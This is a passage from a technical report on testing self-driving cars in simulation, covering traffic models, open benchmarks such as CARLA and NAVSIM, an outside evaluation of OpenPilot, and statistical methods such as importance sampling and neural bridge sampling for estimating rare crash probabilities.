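where *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, *v* is its speed, *v*₀ the speed the driver wants, *s* the gap to the car in front and *s** the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed and with the rate of closing. An engineer can read and adjust each parameter. But such a driver never looks at a phone, and it nearly always brakes in time. Traffic made up of such drivers will produce too few rear-end collisions unless someone adds delays and mistakes, whose frequency then has to be measured too.

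Learned drivers also react, and they can reproduce habits that nobody has written down as rules, but their faults are harder to find. A learned driver may run off the road because people sometimes do or because it was poorly trained, and a crash count doesn't show which.

In 2023, the self-driving company Waymo started the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares traffic models on recorded city driving. Each model receives about one second of a recorded scene and produces 32 simulations of all the road users over the next eight seconds. The realism score measures how probable the recorded outcome is under the distribution of those simulations. Features such as speed, acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and driving off the road are scored separately and combined in a weighted average between 0 and 1. TrajTok, an entry in the 2025 challenge, reported a score of 0.7852.

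That doesn't mean that 79% of its simulations were realistic. The score is useful for ranking models, and a model that regularly drives through other cars will score badly. But the recordings contain hardly any crashes, and eight seconds leaves little time for a long chain of mistakes. If one driver in 100,000 does something dangerous, a model could omit that behaviour with almost no effect on its score, but a crash probability calculated with it could be badly wrong.

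### How many scenarios are enough

Engineers can measure how thoroughly they have sampled the parameter ranges of a logical scenario. Menzel and colleagues note that the established ways of picking representative values are systematic but provide no way to determine meaningful coverage. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) assumes that no logical scenario can fully represent the functional one, because nobody can list every relevant parameter. For example, a team might test every combination of gap and speed for a cut-in without ever varying the height of the sun.

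VVM, another German project, proposed a rule for when to stop searching for phenomena that make traffic dangerous. As Galbas (2020) describes it, experts and data analysts identify possible phenomena, test whether each really has that effect, and continue until the phenomena explain all the relevant cases in the database. This is a sensible way to decide when a database has been fully used, but it cannot reveal what is missing from the database.

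A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited largely to Alan Turing, gives a partial answer. An analyst sorts the recorded situations into types and counts the types that occur exactly once. That count divided by the total number of situations estimates the probability that the next situation will be of a new type. If 10,000 recorded situations include 20 types that occur only once, about one new situation in 500 should be of a type not yet recorded.

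The estimate assumes that future traffic resembles past traffic, and it depends on how finely engineers divide situations into types. It also counts all new types equally, however dangerous they are. Still, it defines "enough" in a way that someone can check. If a fleet drives three million miles without meeting a new type, the formula for failure-free driving gives 95% confidence that new types arise less than once per million miles. If at most one encounter in 100 with a new type is fatal, unlisted types would cause no more than one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate for human drivers. Showing this by counting deaths would take 275 million miles. Three million is enough only if the one-in-100 limit holds, which nobody can measure for situations not yet seen.

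### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can write scenarios much faster than experts can. Some systems turn crash reports and road diagrams into simulated scenes, and others start from a written description of the ODD. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and uses simulation results to guide what it writes next.

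Hodge and colleagues tested the system on a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model drafts a layout of the room, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. The simulator then runs the layout 50 times. If the robot does badly, the system requests similar layouts. Otherwise, it requests one that differs from recent layouts. They compared 512 layouts made this way with 512 from each of two random generators. The language-model layouts caused more failed runs and more collisions. Over the 50 runs of one such layout, which had obstacles crowded around the starting point, the robot hit obstacles 89 times and ran out of time in 15 runs.

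The comparison somewhat favours the language models because they usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, whereas the random generators also drew smaller numbers. A random generator that always filled the room would show how much of the difference came from crowding alone. The language models also covered less of the space of possible layouts, tending to place obstacles in eight directions from the centre. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the system alongside random generation and say it has no absolute measure of coverage.

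The test involved a robot and stationary objects, so it is only indirect evidence about traffic. The more serious objection for driving is that a scenario's plausibility doesn't tell us its frequency. A language model can describe a mattress falling from a van just as a motorcycle overtakes, and the simulator can show that the car handles it badly, but neither can establish how often this happens. Asking the model for a probability doesn't solve this, because people write far more about strange accidents than about uneventful drives.

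Such a scenario is still useful for falsification, where frequency doesn't matter. To include it in a failure rate, engineers have to search the logs for it. If it never appears in ten million miles, they can say with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in about 3.3 million miles. If the simulated car crashes in one in 100 of these cases, the scenario adds at most one crash per 330 million miles, provided that the logs come from the roads where the car will drive and that the simulated crash probability is right.

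## Simulators and open evaluation platforms

Once engineers have chosen a scenario, a simulator runs it with the driving software in control. The simulator supplies what the car's sensors would have measured, receives the software's steering and throttle commands, and computes what happens next.

### One step of a closed-loop run

A simulator advances in small time steps. Suppose each step lasts a twentieth of a second. A car 30 metres ahead is holding a steady speed, and the ego vehicle is closing on it at 10 metres per second.

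The step begins with the world state, which includes every road user's position, heading and speed, as well as the road, the weather and the height of the sun. A renderer turns this into sensor data, such as the image the front camera would capture. The driving system processes the image as it would on a road and returns a command, in this case to brake. A physics model calculates how the car responds, say by slowing at 6 metres per second squared. Driver models determine the other cars' actions, and the simulator moves every road user to its new position.

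The simulator then updates the safety measure, time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. It was 3 seconds when the step began. Braking raises it to 3.04 seconds, whereas without braking it would have fallen to 2.95. A ten-second run repeats the cycle 200 times, and the smallest time to collision is the run's score, *f*(*X*).

A simulator can take longer than a twentieth of a second to draw an image, so the driving software has to use the simulator's clock. Many simulators wait for the software's command before advancing the simulation. This makes runs easier to repeat, but it can hide delays that would make the software too slow for a real road.

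Some platforms leave out the renderer and give the driving system the positions of other road users directly. This makes runs much faster, but they test only planning and control, so they can't reveal perception failures such as failing to detect a pedestrian in low sun.

### Scoring a system without letting it drive

Open-loop testing is even cheaper. The software receives recorded sensor data and predicts a path, and the evaluator measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. Average displacement error is the mean distance over the whole path, and final displacement error is the distance at its end. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes such tests as inexpensive and reproducible, but unable to measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes.

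Suppose a system drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second and never corrects itself. An open-loop test that checks one second at a time starts each prediction from the human driver's position, so it reports an error of only 10 centimetres. In a closed-loop run, the car is two metres off course after 20 seconds. Open-loop tests can also penalise valid choices. If the human driver waited behind a parked van, software that would have passed it safely gets a bad score.

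*Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) notes an earlier warning by Codevilla and colleagues that offline scores may not explain how well vision-based models drive. One example is AD-MLP, a small network that uses no camera images and predicts the car's path mainly from its recent motion. It scored about as well as camera-based systems on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, because much of that driving is simple.

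More varied driving reveals the weaknesses of such a system. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five end-to-end models in scenes rebuilt from real traffic, and AD-MLP had both the largest open-loop error and the worst closed-loop driving. Open-loop scores were therefore somewhat informative there, but they did not rank the models reliably, because two stronger models, UniAD and VAD, swapped places between the two kinds of test.

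Newer open-loop scores do better by checking for collisions and progress as well as distance from the human's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results on NAVSIM, which scores short plans against recorded traffic, with results on Bench2Drive, which tests driving in closed loop. The eight methods with complete results on both benchmarks ranked in a similar but not identical order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the same order).

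With only eight methods, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1, by a standard approximation. The breakdown is also less reassuring about safety than the total, because NAVSIM's collision score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for its progress score. Very cautious methods ranked highly on NAVSIM but lost points in closed loop for driving slowly or running out of time. Much of the agreement therefore comes from both benchmarks rewarding cars that keep moving.

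Closed-loop scores have their own sources of error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that these scores depend on the simulator's physics, chance events in the scenario, and the controller that turns a planned path into steering. It recommends testing on real recordings and in at least one closed-loop simulator with reactive traffic.

### The 2018 toolchain

O'Kelly and colleagues built a simulator that had to run a complete driving system and give the surrounding drivers new behaviour in every run. They divided the work among separate programs. Unreal Engine 4, a video-game engine, drew the camera images. Other programs calculated the physics and controlled the traffic, and a search program chose the conditions for each run. The programs exchanged messages through the ZeroMQ software library, so they could run on different machines.

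This design made better use of hardware. A desktop computer might run only one copy of Unreal Engine but ten physics simulations, so a single program containing both would leave most of the physics capacity idle. On a cluster, the search program started as many physics and rendering workers as it needed, and another program collected their results.

The team reported speeds of up to 30 times real time per processor. Runs with the camera-based driver were about 15 times slower than runs without images, which suggests roughly twice real time. With 100 processors, simulating RAND's figure of 275 million miles at 30 mph would take about four months at 30 times real time and more than five years at twice real time. Rendering is a large part of why testers of camera-based cars need statistical methods that require fewer runs.

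The camera-based driver also used simulated lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. NVIDIA's network chose the steering, while a separate network used the lidar data to control the throttle.

A reviewer of the paper wrote that O'Kelly and colleagues had confirmed they would open-source everything. The published paper calls the toolchain open-source and links to videos and to public code for NVIDIA's network, but not to the toolchain. It is unclear whether the complete code was ever public, let alone maintained.

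*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) kept the traffic model and the risk calculation but replaced the original simulator with CARLA, an established open-source one. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) took the statistical work further. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha worked at Trustworthy AI, a company Waymo later acquired, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New startup Qualified Health aims to build infrastructure for generative AI*. The business directory The Org dates the purchase to 2021.

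### What the open platforms simulate

Researchers today can choose among several public platforms, which differ in how much of the car they test.

| Platform | What it simulates | What it scores | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA with Bench2Drive | Artificial towns with rendered sensor data and reacting traffic | Route completed, with penalties for infractions | Artificial images and short routes |
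| nuPlan | Recorded city traffic as positions and shapes, with replayed or rule-based road users | Collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort | Largely a test of planning |
| NAVSIM | A four-second plan made from real sensor data, with replayed traffic | Collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort | The system never sees the results of its actions |
| Waymax | Recorded traffic as boxes, with replayed or simulated road users | Collisions, leaving the road, wrong-way driving and distance from the recording | No perception |
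| AlpaSim | Camera views rebuilt from recorded drives, in closed loop | Close encounters and leaving the road, among others | Images get worse away from the recorded path |

CARLA is the oldest of these. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in the 2017 paper *CARLA*, with free digital towns, buildings and vehicles, and adjustable sensors and weather. They used it to compare a modular driving system with two end-to-end networks. CARLA 0.10, released in December 2024, moved to Unreal Engine 5, but Bench2Drive was built on the older 0.9 series. A camera-based system may score differently on the new engine's images, so results should be reported with the CARLA version number.

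Bench2Drive, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 220 routes of about 150 metres. Each contains one difficult situation, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out, so a researcher can see which situations a system handles badly. On the long routes of earlier CARLA tests, an early mistake could end a run and leave most of the situations untested.

nuPlan comes from the self-driving company Motional and is mainly a test of planners. Using it in 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that a simple rule-based planner could beat learned ones in closed loop despite scoring poorly in open loop. NAVSIM grew out of the same recordings and works with real camera images, which avoids any doubt about whether rendered images look right. In exchange, it gives up the feedback that makes a test closed-loop.

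Waymax, released by Waymo in 2023, is built for speed. It represents road users from Waymo's published recordings as simple boxes, so researchers don't need to process raw sensor data, as Autonomous Vehicle International explains. According to Waymo, users can move a vehicle either by setting its new position directly or by applying a simplified steering model that treats the car as a bicycle. The simulator takes ten steps per second and flags any movement that a real vehicle could not make.

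### Worlds rebuilt from recordings or generated by a model

Artists can build a convincing virtual town by hand, but they can't model every street where a company wants to operate. Reconstruction instead builds the scene from a recorded drive. Software adjusts a three-dimensional model, often made of millions of small coloured blobs, until its views from the recorded camera positions match the recorded images. The software can then draw the scene from positions the camera never occupied. If it models the other vehicles separately, an engineer can also move or remove them.

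NVIDIA's AlpaSim, released in late 2025, uses such reconstructions. Its design resembles that of the 2018 toolchain. The driving system, renderer and physics run as separate services that exchange messages, so a tester can replace one without rewriting the others.

Reconstruction works best close to the recorded path. If the ego vehicle swerves into the next lane, the renderer has to show surfaces that the camera saw only at an angle or not at all, and a perception network may fail because of blurred images that no real camera would produce. This is a problem for safety testing because emergency manoeuvres are the most likely to leave the recorded path. The second version of NAVSIM, from 2025, uses reconstruction to prepare images from positions near that path, which tests recovery from small deviations without a full closed-loop run.

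A generative world model is less tied to recordings and can produce a drive that never took place. Engineers train a large network on video and other sensor data to predict what the sensors will show next, given what they showed before and what the car does. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. It generates matching camera and lidar data, and Waymo's examples include scenes with a tornado and an elephant. Engineers can control the simulation with driving commands, a changed road layout or a written prompt.

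A generative model can produce scenes, such as a tornado, that would be dangerous or impossible to stage. A conventional simulator's world state gives the exact distance between two cars, but if a model produces only sensor data, the tester has to estimate that distance from the generated images. Objects may also change shape or vanish, because there is no physics model to prevent it. Prompting for a tornado also gives no information about how often tornadoes occur, a problem shared by scenarios that language models write.

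Waymo's model is for the company's own use, so outsiders cannot rerun its tests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes simulation as essential for both training and testing its cars in closed loop. If the same simulator is used for both, a car may learn to exploit the simulator's errors and then score well because of them. Using different simulators for training and testing would reduce this risk, but would not remove it if both simulators were trained on the same recordings.

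### An outside test of OpenPilot

OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system made by Comma AI, steers, accelerates and brakes on highways while a human driver supervises. By 2019, owners had installed it in more than 4,500 vehicles and driven more than 10 million miles with it. Its code was public, so Norden and colleagues, who had no connection with Comma AI, could test it without the company's help. They described their work as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system of this kind.

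Running OpenPilot in a simulator took considerable engineering because it ran on a dashboard device with its own camera and processor, and Comma AI distributed the neural networks only in compiled form. The team made a modified version, TestPilot, that ran on ordinary cloud servers. A substitute camera driver passed CARLA's images to the networks, and CARLA's clock replaced the real one. OpenPilot's components normally exchange messages without waiting for one another, which can change the order of events between runs. TestPilot therefore ran the control components in a fixed order.

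The version of OpenPilot tested in the simulator differed somewhat from the one customers used. Most cars with OpenPilot also had radar to help detect vehicles, but CARLA had no radar model at the time. The team left out the feature that switches OpenPilot off when the driver looks away. To save time, they also moved the final stage of control, which runs 100 times per second to follow the planned path, into the simulator.

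Each run placed OpenPilot and five other cars on a one-kilometre stretch of highway with a right-hand bend. The cars started at 15 to 25 metres per second, and a run lasted at most ten seconds. The model trained on Californian traffic controlled the other cars. The team counted a failure whenever the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes crashes and extremely close calls. They measured this time between the outlines of the vehicles, not from the centre of the car as in 2018.

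About one run in 10,000 failed. At 20 metres per second, a ten-second run covers 200 metres, so the rate is about one failure per 1,250 miles.

The failures fell into four groups, defined by the weather (direct sunlight or rain) and the difference in speed between the cars (small or large). In one run, sunlight blinded the camera and OpenPilot drove into the back of another car. In another, it detected the edges of its lane incorrectly because of rain. Collisions were glancing when the speed difference was small and violent when it was large.

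In the workshop version, Norden and colleagues mainly blamed the vision system. The fuller version traced one of the sunlight crashes to how the planner used the vision system's output. The average estimate of the position of the car ahead had jumped forward, but the vision system had correctly reported high uncertainty. The planner did not allow for that uncertainty. It planned a path that was safe relative to the average estimate and accelerated into the car. Neither part failed badly on its own, so separate tests would probably have missed the problem.

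The estimated failure rate is less reliable than this diagnosis. The weather distribution was assumed rather than measured. Its published formula produces heavy rain in about 42% of runs, far more often than on most highways, and rain was a major cause of failure. The reference estimate also came from about 160,000 plain random runs, which would include only about 16 failures at a rate of one in 10,000. With so few failures, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about one failure every 770 miles to one every 2,200.

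As a rough check, one failure per 1,250 miles would imply about 8,000 crashes or extremely close calls over 10 million miles of real use, but Norden and colleagues knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Attentive drivers, radar and better weather could explain much of the gap, so the rate is best read as describing unsupervised, camera-only driving in an unusually wet simulation. With strong caveats, the team also compared the rate with how often human drivers took over from automated systems, including Waymo's (once per 11,000 miles) and OpenPilot itself (once per hour). Companies each decide when a driver should take over, so these figures are weak evidence of which system is safer.

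Norden and colleagues reported how many miles they simulated, but not what the work cost in money. Their comparison of sampling methods took about 40,000 simulated miles, or roughly 37 days of continuous driving for one car. Their faster method needed about a hundredth as many runs as plain random sampling for the same precision. The porting work is harder to estimate, but a company that already simulates its own system would avoid most of it.

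### What openness contributes to assurance

The OpenPilot study shows the strongest argument for open systems and simulators. Outsiders found a fault, traced it to the connection between two components, and published enough detail for others to dispute the estimated rate. Readers can calculate the 42% figure for rain only because the weather formula is public. If Comma AI had reported one failure per 1,250 miles without the formula, nobody outside the company could have noticed the problem.

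Shared platforms also give researchers common baselines. When two teams run their systems on the same routes in the same version of CARLA, a difference in score is more likely to come from the systems themselves. Others can repeat the runs, but game engines and neural networks can introduce small variations, so a careful comparison needs several repetitions.

A leaderboard score does not estimate risk. In CARLA's standard scoring, hitting a pedestrian halves the score for that route. A car that completes every route but hits a pedestrian on one in ten would average 95 out of 100, while a car that hits nobody but stops nine-tenths of the way along each route would get 90. This ranking may suit research on driving ability, but a safety authority would not accept it.

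Even a perfect result on Bench2Drive would prove little about rare failures. If a system completed all 220 routes, and the routes were a random sample of the situations it would meet, the formula for failure-free tests would give 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 1.4% of such situations. The routes total about 20 miles, and Jia and colleagues chose them to be difficult, so they are not a random sample.

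Different tests can also produce different results for the same systems. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) compared results from the CARLA Leaderboard with those from CCTest, a method that concentrates on critical situations. The results differed significantly, partly because the two evaluations generated test cases and judged risk differently.

A fixed test becomes weaker over time once it is published, because developers can train on its routes or keep the version of their software that scores best on them. Norden and colleagues argued that repeated use of a small set of cases leads to this kind of overfitting, and wanted tests that change as the software does. A platform can keep some routes secret, but developers can still learn a little about them from the score of each submission.

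Robotaxi companies seldom submit their driving systems to public leaderboards, so most published results concern research models. Those models may also lack safeguards found in commercial cars. Waymo, for instance, has a separate onboard layer that checks the paths its generative model produces, and a benchmark that tested only the model would not evaluate that layer.

Companies that keep their software private for commercial reasons can still let outsiders test it. In Norden and colleagues' design, the tester sends the conditions for a run and receives one number back, the safety measure. The company could keep its code, its sensor data and even the exact meaning of the conditions confidential. An outsider could estimate a failure rate for a proprietary car, but would have to trust that the company's simulator was accurate and that the software tested was the same as the software on the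 road.

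## Finding rare failures and estimating their probability

Engineers use simulators to find failures, so that they can repair the causes, and to estimate how often failures happen. A search for failures can ignore probability, but estimating their frequency requires tracking how likely each simulated run would be in ordinary traffic.

Sinha and colleagues point out that in an unstructured setting such as a city, it is trivial to show that some failure exists. They consider it more useful to know how often failures happen and which kinds are most likely. Developers still need to find individual failures, though, because they can't tell what to fix from a probability alone.

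### Searching for any failure

Falsification is the search for any violation of a safety requirement. Engineers guide this search with a numerical safety score that falls as the system gets closer to a violation, because pass-or-fail results alone would give no guidance until a run failed.

Suppose the requirement is that the ego vehicle must not hit a car that cuts in 30 metres ahead, and the score is the smallest gap during the run. The ego vehicle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If it is closing at 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 5 metres before braking and 8.3 metres during braking, leaving 16.7 metres. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, only 3.8 metres remain. Both runs pass, but the score falls as the closing speed rises, so the search program tries a higher speed, and at 17 metres per second the cars collide. This is black-box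 testing because the program works without any information about reaction times or brakes.

Other requirements can be scored in the same way. For "always stay at least two metres away", the score is the smallest gap in metres minus two, and a negative score means a violation. If there are several requirements, the program can use the lowest score, but engineers first have to put the scores on a common scale, for example by deciding how many metres of clearance count as much as one second of warning.

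A search can get stuck at a near miss where every small change makes the run safer, even though very different conditions would cause a crash. Restarting from many different conditions helps, but a search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety because a better search might have found one. Finding a failure proves that the system can violate the requirement in the simulator, but the scenario may be absurd, such as a driver swerving across three lanes to hit the ego vehicle.

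### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing reduces the number of absurd cases by looking for the most likely failure. It treats a run as a sequence of small disturbances, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading, each with a known probability. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances. It earns reward for causing a failure and loses reward for each improbable disturbance. If the run ends safely, it also loses reward according to how far the system was from failing.

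Suppose each disturbance follows a bell curve. One crash needs a single disturbance of four standard deviations, and another needs four disturbances of 1.5 standard deviations each. The logarithm of a bell curve falls by half the square of the distance from the centre in standard deviations, so the total drop is 4²/2 = 8 for the first crash and 4 × 1.5²/2 = 4.5 for the second. The second is therefore about 33 times as likely (e³·⁵), and the program should rank it higher. An engineer who considers only single large disturbances could easily miss it.

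Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and advises them to climb or descend. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes its use on a prototype in simulated encounters between aircraft. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft breach the horizontal and vertical separation limits at the same time. The search program controlled the simulator's random-number generator, so it did not need access to the prototype's internal workings. It found likely sequences of events that ended in near collisions. A second version ran two simulators side by side to look for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, succeeded. Such cases help in deciding whether to replace a system, because the new one could be safer on average but worse in some situations.

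The same approach works for cars. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which the program controlled a pedestrian's movements and the noise in a car's sensors, using probabilities based on expert knowledge.

They also say the method's main weakness is that it may settle on a single type of failure. In their example, a controller balances an upright pendulum, and adaptive stress testing concentrates on one way of making it fall. The most likely failure can also be a small part of the total risk. If the likeliest crash happens once in ten million runs and a thousand other crashes each happen once in 100 million, the others together are 100 times as common.

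### How many runs plain sampling needs

The total risk is the probability *p* = *P*₀( *f*(*X*) ≤ γ ), where *P*₀ is the model of ordinary traffic, *f* is the safety score and γ is the danger threshold. The simplest way to estimate it is plain random sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo. The tester draws *N* situations from *P*₀, runs them all and reports the share that fail.

Each run either fails, with probability *p*, or does not, so the share has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Dividing by *p* gives the relative error *e*. When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is almost 1, and so

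*N* ≈ 1/(*p e*²).

Estimating the failure probability *p* with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures, however rare failures are. A safer car therefore needs more runs, about 100 billion if *p* is one in a billion.

Only the failures in a plain random sample have much effect on the estimated failure probability, but most of the computing time goes to simulating uneventful driving. Two main methods use this time better. One samples dangerous situations more often and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. The other approaches the failures in stages.

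### Importance sampling

Let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability density of situation *x* in ordinary traffic, and let *q*(*x*) be its density under a different distribution that the tester has chosen. The failure probability is the total density of the failing situations. Multiplying and dividing by *q* leaves it unchanged:

*p* = ∫ 1[*f*(*x*) ≤ γ] *p*₀(*x*) d*x* = ∫ 1[*f*(*x*) ≤ γ] × (*p*₀(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × *q*(*x*) d*x*.

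Here 1[…] equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The last expression is an average over situations drawn from *q*, in which each failure has weight *w*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. The tester can therefore draw *N* situations from *q*, add up the weights of the failures and divide by *N*.

For example, suppose one cut-in in 100 is very close, but the simulator makes half of them very close. A crash in a very close cut-in then counts as 0.01/0.5, or one fiftieth of a crash, and a crash in any other cut-in counts as 0.99/0.5, or nearly two. The estimate is correct on average as long as the simulator's distribution, *q*, gives some probability to every situation that can occur and cause a failure.

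A bell curve shows how much this can save. Let *Z* follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the system fails when *Z* is above 4. The exact probability is about 3.2 in 100,000, so plain sampling needs about 3.2 million runs for a relative error of 10%. Now move the mean of the sampling distribution to 4. About half the samples fail, and each failure has the weight

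*w*(*z*) = exp(8 − 4*z*).

At *z* = 4 this is about 0.00034, and at *z* = 5 it is about 0.000006. The average squared contribution of a run is e¹⁶ × *P*(*Z* > 8), or 5.5 times *p*². Subtracting *p*² leaves a variance of 4.5 *p*² per run, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes 4.5/0.1², or about 450 runs. Plain sampling takes 7,000 times as many.

The ideal *q* is ordinary traffic restricted to the situations that fail. Every sample would then have the same weight, *p*, so a single run would give the exact answer. Testers can't use this distribution directly because its formula contains *p*, the number they are looking for, but practical methods can try to approximate it.

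### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method looks for the distribution closest to this ideal within a family that is easy to sample from, such as bell curves with different means. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The early samples may contain no failures at all, so the method begins with an easier threshold and tightens it in each round:

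1. Draw a batch of situations from the current distribution, which at first is *P*₀.
2. Run them and sort them by safety score.
3. Set a temporary threshold that only the worst few per cent reach, but never make it stricter than the real threshold γ.
4. Weight each of the worst runs by *p*₀/*q*, so that situations that are common in real traffic count for more.
5. Fit a new distribution to the weighted runs, and return to step 1.

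Suppose failures occur when *Z* exceeds 4, and the tester uses large batches with a cut-off at the worst 10%. The method then takes three rounds. The worst tenth of an ordinary sample lies above 1.28 and averages 1.76, so the mean moves to 1.76. The worst tenth of the next batch lies above 3.04 and averages 3.32 after weighting, so the mean moves to 3.32. In the third batch more than a tenth of the samples exceed 4, so the method uses the failure threshold itself and the mean moves to 4.23. The tester then draws a fresh sample from the final distribution to estimate *p*.

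Driving simulations have many more variables, and weights become unstable when a sampler changes many of them at once. Suppose there are 404 independent variables, each following a bell curve, and the sampler shifts each one by a tenth of a standard deviation. The average squared weight is exp(404 × 0.1²), or about 57. If the shifts are two tenths, the average is about ten million, and a few runs with enormous weights can determine the estimate.

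### The 2018 highway experiment

O'Kelly and colleagues faced this problem because their model of driving behaviour had 404 variable weights. In their six-vehicle scene on Interstate 80, the sampler could change the starting positions, directions and speeds, as well as the other drivers' behaviour. The team let the mean of each behavioural weight move by at most 0.01 to keep the calculation stable and the driving human-like.

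They tested the driver that steered with NVIDIA's camera-based network and another that relied mainly on simulated lidar. They scored each run by its shortest time to collision. For the lidar driver, they compared 100,000 runs from the cross-entropy sampler with 100,000 plain runs, and used a separate plain sample of 1.3 million runs as a reference. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

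| Time to collision at or below | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 seconds | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

At the rarest threshold, the standard error fell from 14.1 to 8.9 per million. This is a 2.5-fold reduction in variance (the square of the standard error), so plain sampling would need about 2.5 times as many runs for the same precision. The variance fell about 4.4-fold at 0.15 seconds and did not fall at 0.20 seconds.

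Even the 2.5-fold figure is uncertain, because the rate of 20 per million comes from just two events in 100,000 plain runs. If the true rate is 12.4 per million, as estimated from the large sample, the typical error of 100,000 plain runs would be 11.1 per million, and the reduction would be only about 1.6-fold.

The comparison also leaves out the runs used to train the sampler, which for the lidar driver came to 500,000 (100 rounds of 5,000). Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5 per million at the rarest threshold, half that of the cross-entropy method. The training was partly for tuning the method, and training for the camera-based driver took only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. For that driver, the method saved runs even with training included, since it cut the error at the rarest threshold from 46 to 18 per million with 50,000 runs for each estimate.

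In their abstract, O'Kelly and colleagues claim a speed-up of "10-300P times" over real-world testing, where *P* is the number of processors. This combines the simulator's speed, up to 30 times real time per processor, with a statistical gain from the sampler, which produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. Most of the claimed speed-up therefore comes from fast computers rather than from statistics. The paper does not show how 10 and 300 were calculated, and multiplying the largest figures, 30 and 20, would give 600. Counting events also overstates the statistical gain, because events with very unequal weights add less precision than the same number of events from plain sampling.

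The events counted were runs in which the minimum time to collision fell below a threshold, not crashes. Because time to collision was measured from the car's centre, it stayed above zero even when two cars touched. The supplementary videos include a crash with a minimum of 0.56 seconds, which would not have counted at any threshold tested, and a run without a crash with a minimum of 0.23 seconds, which would have counted at the 0.25-second threshold. The estimated probabilities are therefore neither upper nor lower limits on the probability of a crash.

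The sampler also helped with diagnosis. It learned to box in the car under test, raised the speed of the vehicles behind by 20%, and made the drivers switch lanes and brake hard more often. Because each dangerous run came with its probability in ordinary traffic, engineers could start with the failures most likely to happen on a road.

### Approaching failures in stages

Multilevel splitting is the simplest method that works in stages. A failure with a probability of one in 100,000 can be reached in five steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The tester runs 1,000 ordinary situations and keeps the 100 with the worst scores. Small random changes to those 100 produce a new batch of 1,000, all at least as bad as the first cut-off and with the same relative frequencies as under *P*₀. The tester keeps the worst 100 of these and continues until the cut-off reaches γ. Multiplying the fractions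 kept at the five stages gives the failure probability.

If the runs in each batch were independent, 5,000 runs would give a relative error of about 21%. Plain sampling would need over two million runs to match that. In practice each new run resembles the one it came from, so the reduction in runs is smaller. If all the surviving runs come from one kind of failure, the method may never find the other kinds.

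Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes three changes. First, it replaces the hard cut-offs with a gradual penalty that makes a situation less probable the further its score is above γ. The penalty grows from stage to stage, and the method uses "bridges" between neighbouring stages to estimate the ratios that multiply to give *p*. Second, it uses the gradient of the safety score to find the small change to a situation that would lower the score fastest. Third, it uses a neural network to reshape the samples at each stage to resemble a standard bell curve. Neighbouring stages then overlap more, which makes the ratios more accurate.

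On each problem, every method had the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000, and each test was repeated ten times. The table shows the mean squared relative error. A value of 1 means the typical error was as large as the probability itself.

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 in 100,000 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
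| Rocket 2 | 24 in 100,000 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Mountain car | 1.6 in 100,000 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.095 |
| Racing network A | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Racing network B | about 0.95 in 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

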